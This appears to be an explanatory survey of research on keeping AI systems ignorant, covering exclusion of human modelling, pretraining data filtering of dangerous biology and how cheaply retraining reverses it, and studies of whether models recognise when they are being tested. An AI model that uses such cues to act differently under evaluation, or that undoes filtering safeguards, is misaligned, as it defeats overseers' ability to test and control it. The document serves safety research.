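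The main difficulty is that facts are linked. Yudkowsky asks how an AI could predict everything else in the world well without modeling what is in someone's basement. It might build something that wasn't technically a model of the basement but did the same job. A good mathematician could hardly avoid learning whether 333 is prime, since they could find that it is divisible by 3 either by adding up its digits to get 9 or by multiplying 3 by 111.

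The same could happen with minds. Suppose a warehouse program isn't allowed to model the managers at its suppliers but has to predict the suppliers' prices. It could learn a formula in which prices rise after a late payment and fall after a competitor's offer. The formula wouldn't mention managers, but it would predict much of their behavior.

Yudkowsky notes that a practical exclusion might not have to be perfect, but wrote in 2015 that nobody had investigated how to build one that the AI wouldn't want to remove. The forum post *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that exclusions are probably "metastable", because a capable AI may find that it has to undo them to do its job, but it gives only one scenario. A comment on the Arbital page suggests that if an AI is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something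 deeper is probably wrong with it.

### Withholding the data

Removing facts from the training data is simpler. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text on biology that could be relevant to weapons, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For safety, they measured the effect with questions on related but harmless knowledge.

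Their filter first searched each document for listed terms, such as "pathogen", and kept the roughly 92 percent that had fewer than two. One version removed all the rest. Another used a small language model to check the flagged documents in the last stage of training, and removed only about half of them. This check took less than 1 percent as much computation as training the main model.

The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on general knowledge, but no better than chance on the harder of two tests of weapons-related biology. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either. But 300 million tokens is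 only about 1/1,800 of the original training data.

The filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues asked them 1,000 questions about research papers and included the abstract containing the answer, the models did well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous text largely prevented this, but no safeguard they tested withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

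Filtering a subject out of the training data held larger models back more than smaller ones in experiments, although a larger model might be able to infer the missing facts from what remains. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed individual medical words and phrases, the largest model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was less effective, and the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models were also slightly worse at biology.

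Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in models that predict the properties of proteins, reported in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They removed viral proteins from the training data and increased the models' size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. For non-viral proteins, the increase in size improved the filtered models' predictions of the effects of mutations 99 percent as much as it improved those of unfiltered models, but for viral proteins the improvement was only 36 percent as large.

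Retraining on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance and cost less than $80, even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Both figures are for someone who already has the data and the skill to use it. Assembling the data can cost more, since the biology data that O'Brien and colleagues used came from a project that cost over $200,000. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to dangerous data or to the models themselves.

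Developers can make retraining harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, added a step that made the model worse at predicting some of them. They then counted how many tokens of medical text the model needed to match an unfiltered model's performance on such text.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering with suppression |
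|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression made recovery take 20 times as long for the largest model, but the 2 million tokens it took are still only about a ten-thousandth of the model's original training data. These counts aren't comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which measured how well models answered questions rather than how well they predicted text.

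*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep sensitive knowledge in separate parts of the network that a developer can remove. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, this worked about as well as filtering sensitive data out of the training set. It worked much better than filtering when labels identified only part of the sensitive data, which is likely in practice because no filter finds everything.

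### Do larger models recognize tests better?

Filtering is less useful for hiding tests, because the clues are often in the test itself. Researchers look for signs that a model recognizes a test by using a probe, a simple calculation on the network's internal activity meant to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. A probe that scores 0.5 does no better than chance, and a score of 1 is perfect.

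In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) examined 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They reported that probe scores rose with size along a smooth curve. They left the Qwen models, whose scores didn't rise with size, out of this analysis because of unusual results and concerns that these models had seen test material in training.

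Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models, including six from Qwen, and found no common trend. The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the models' accuracy when Manek asked them whether a prompt came from a test. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Parameters | Probe score | Correct when asked |
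|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |

Apart from Qwen, the two studies used different models, so both sets of measurements could be right. Together they don't support a general rule that larger models recognize tests better. Both studies also report the highest score from any layer of a network, which can favor networks with more layers.

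The distinction itself is widespread. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found probe scores above 0.7 in all six models they studied, which had 7 billion to 49 billion parameters. In the two models they could examine at different stages of training, the distinction was already present after the initial training on text and became clearer when the models learned from examples of good responses.

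At least 93.9 percent of each model's responses showed no sign of recognizing a test, and the probe scores barely predicted which responses would show one. A high probe score shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. But when Heidari and colleagues artificially strengthened the internal signal for a test, the models' responses mentioned tests more often, so the signal can affect what a model writes. They also cite an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model's responses too often stated that the model was in a test.

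As models get larger, the cues they use to recognize tests may change more consistently than their accuracy does. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to classify prompts and explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90 percent of the reasons concerned format or artificial-looking details, such as multiple-choice answers. In models with around 12 billion, that share was about 60 percent, and about 35 percent of the reasons concerned the prompt's purpose or a test the model remembered. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but an editing experiment also suggests that larger models rely less on surface cues. Rewriting prompts to remove telltale wording changed the verdict from "test" to "real use" 56 percent of the time for a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters,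 and 40.5 percent of the time for one with 12 billion.

Better-disguised tests may therefore work for a while, but a more capable model can use subtler clues. A test that matched real use exactly would contain no clues. Developers can come close by replaying real requests. Matching real use is harder when the test involves something they can't safely allow, such as access to a real power grid, because a simulated grid may differ from a real one in ways the model can detect.

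### What a lasting blind spot costs

How long a blind spot lasts depends on what would fill it, and the cost of keeping it varies accordingly.

| What the AI doesn't model | What would end the ignorance | Cost of maintaining it |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions too expensive to work out | Cheaper computation, larger budgets or higher stakes | Worse performance on the main job |
| Specialized facts missing from its training data | Retraining, a search tool or a document in the prompt | Little computation, some related knowledge and control over access |
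| Human minds | Substitute models that predict the same behavior | Constant monitoring and the loss of many useful abilities |
| Whether a task is a test | Clues in the task | Tests that closely match real use |

A model is most likely to stay ignorant of facts left out of its training data, especially if the developer runs it on its own servers. Outsiders then can't retrain the model without permission, and the developer can restrict what it looks up. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a developer could give the model a database of sensitive knowledge only when it works for trusted users. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the missing text can put it in a prompt, and anyone with enough of it can retrain the model.
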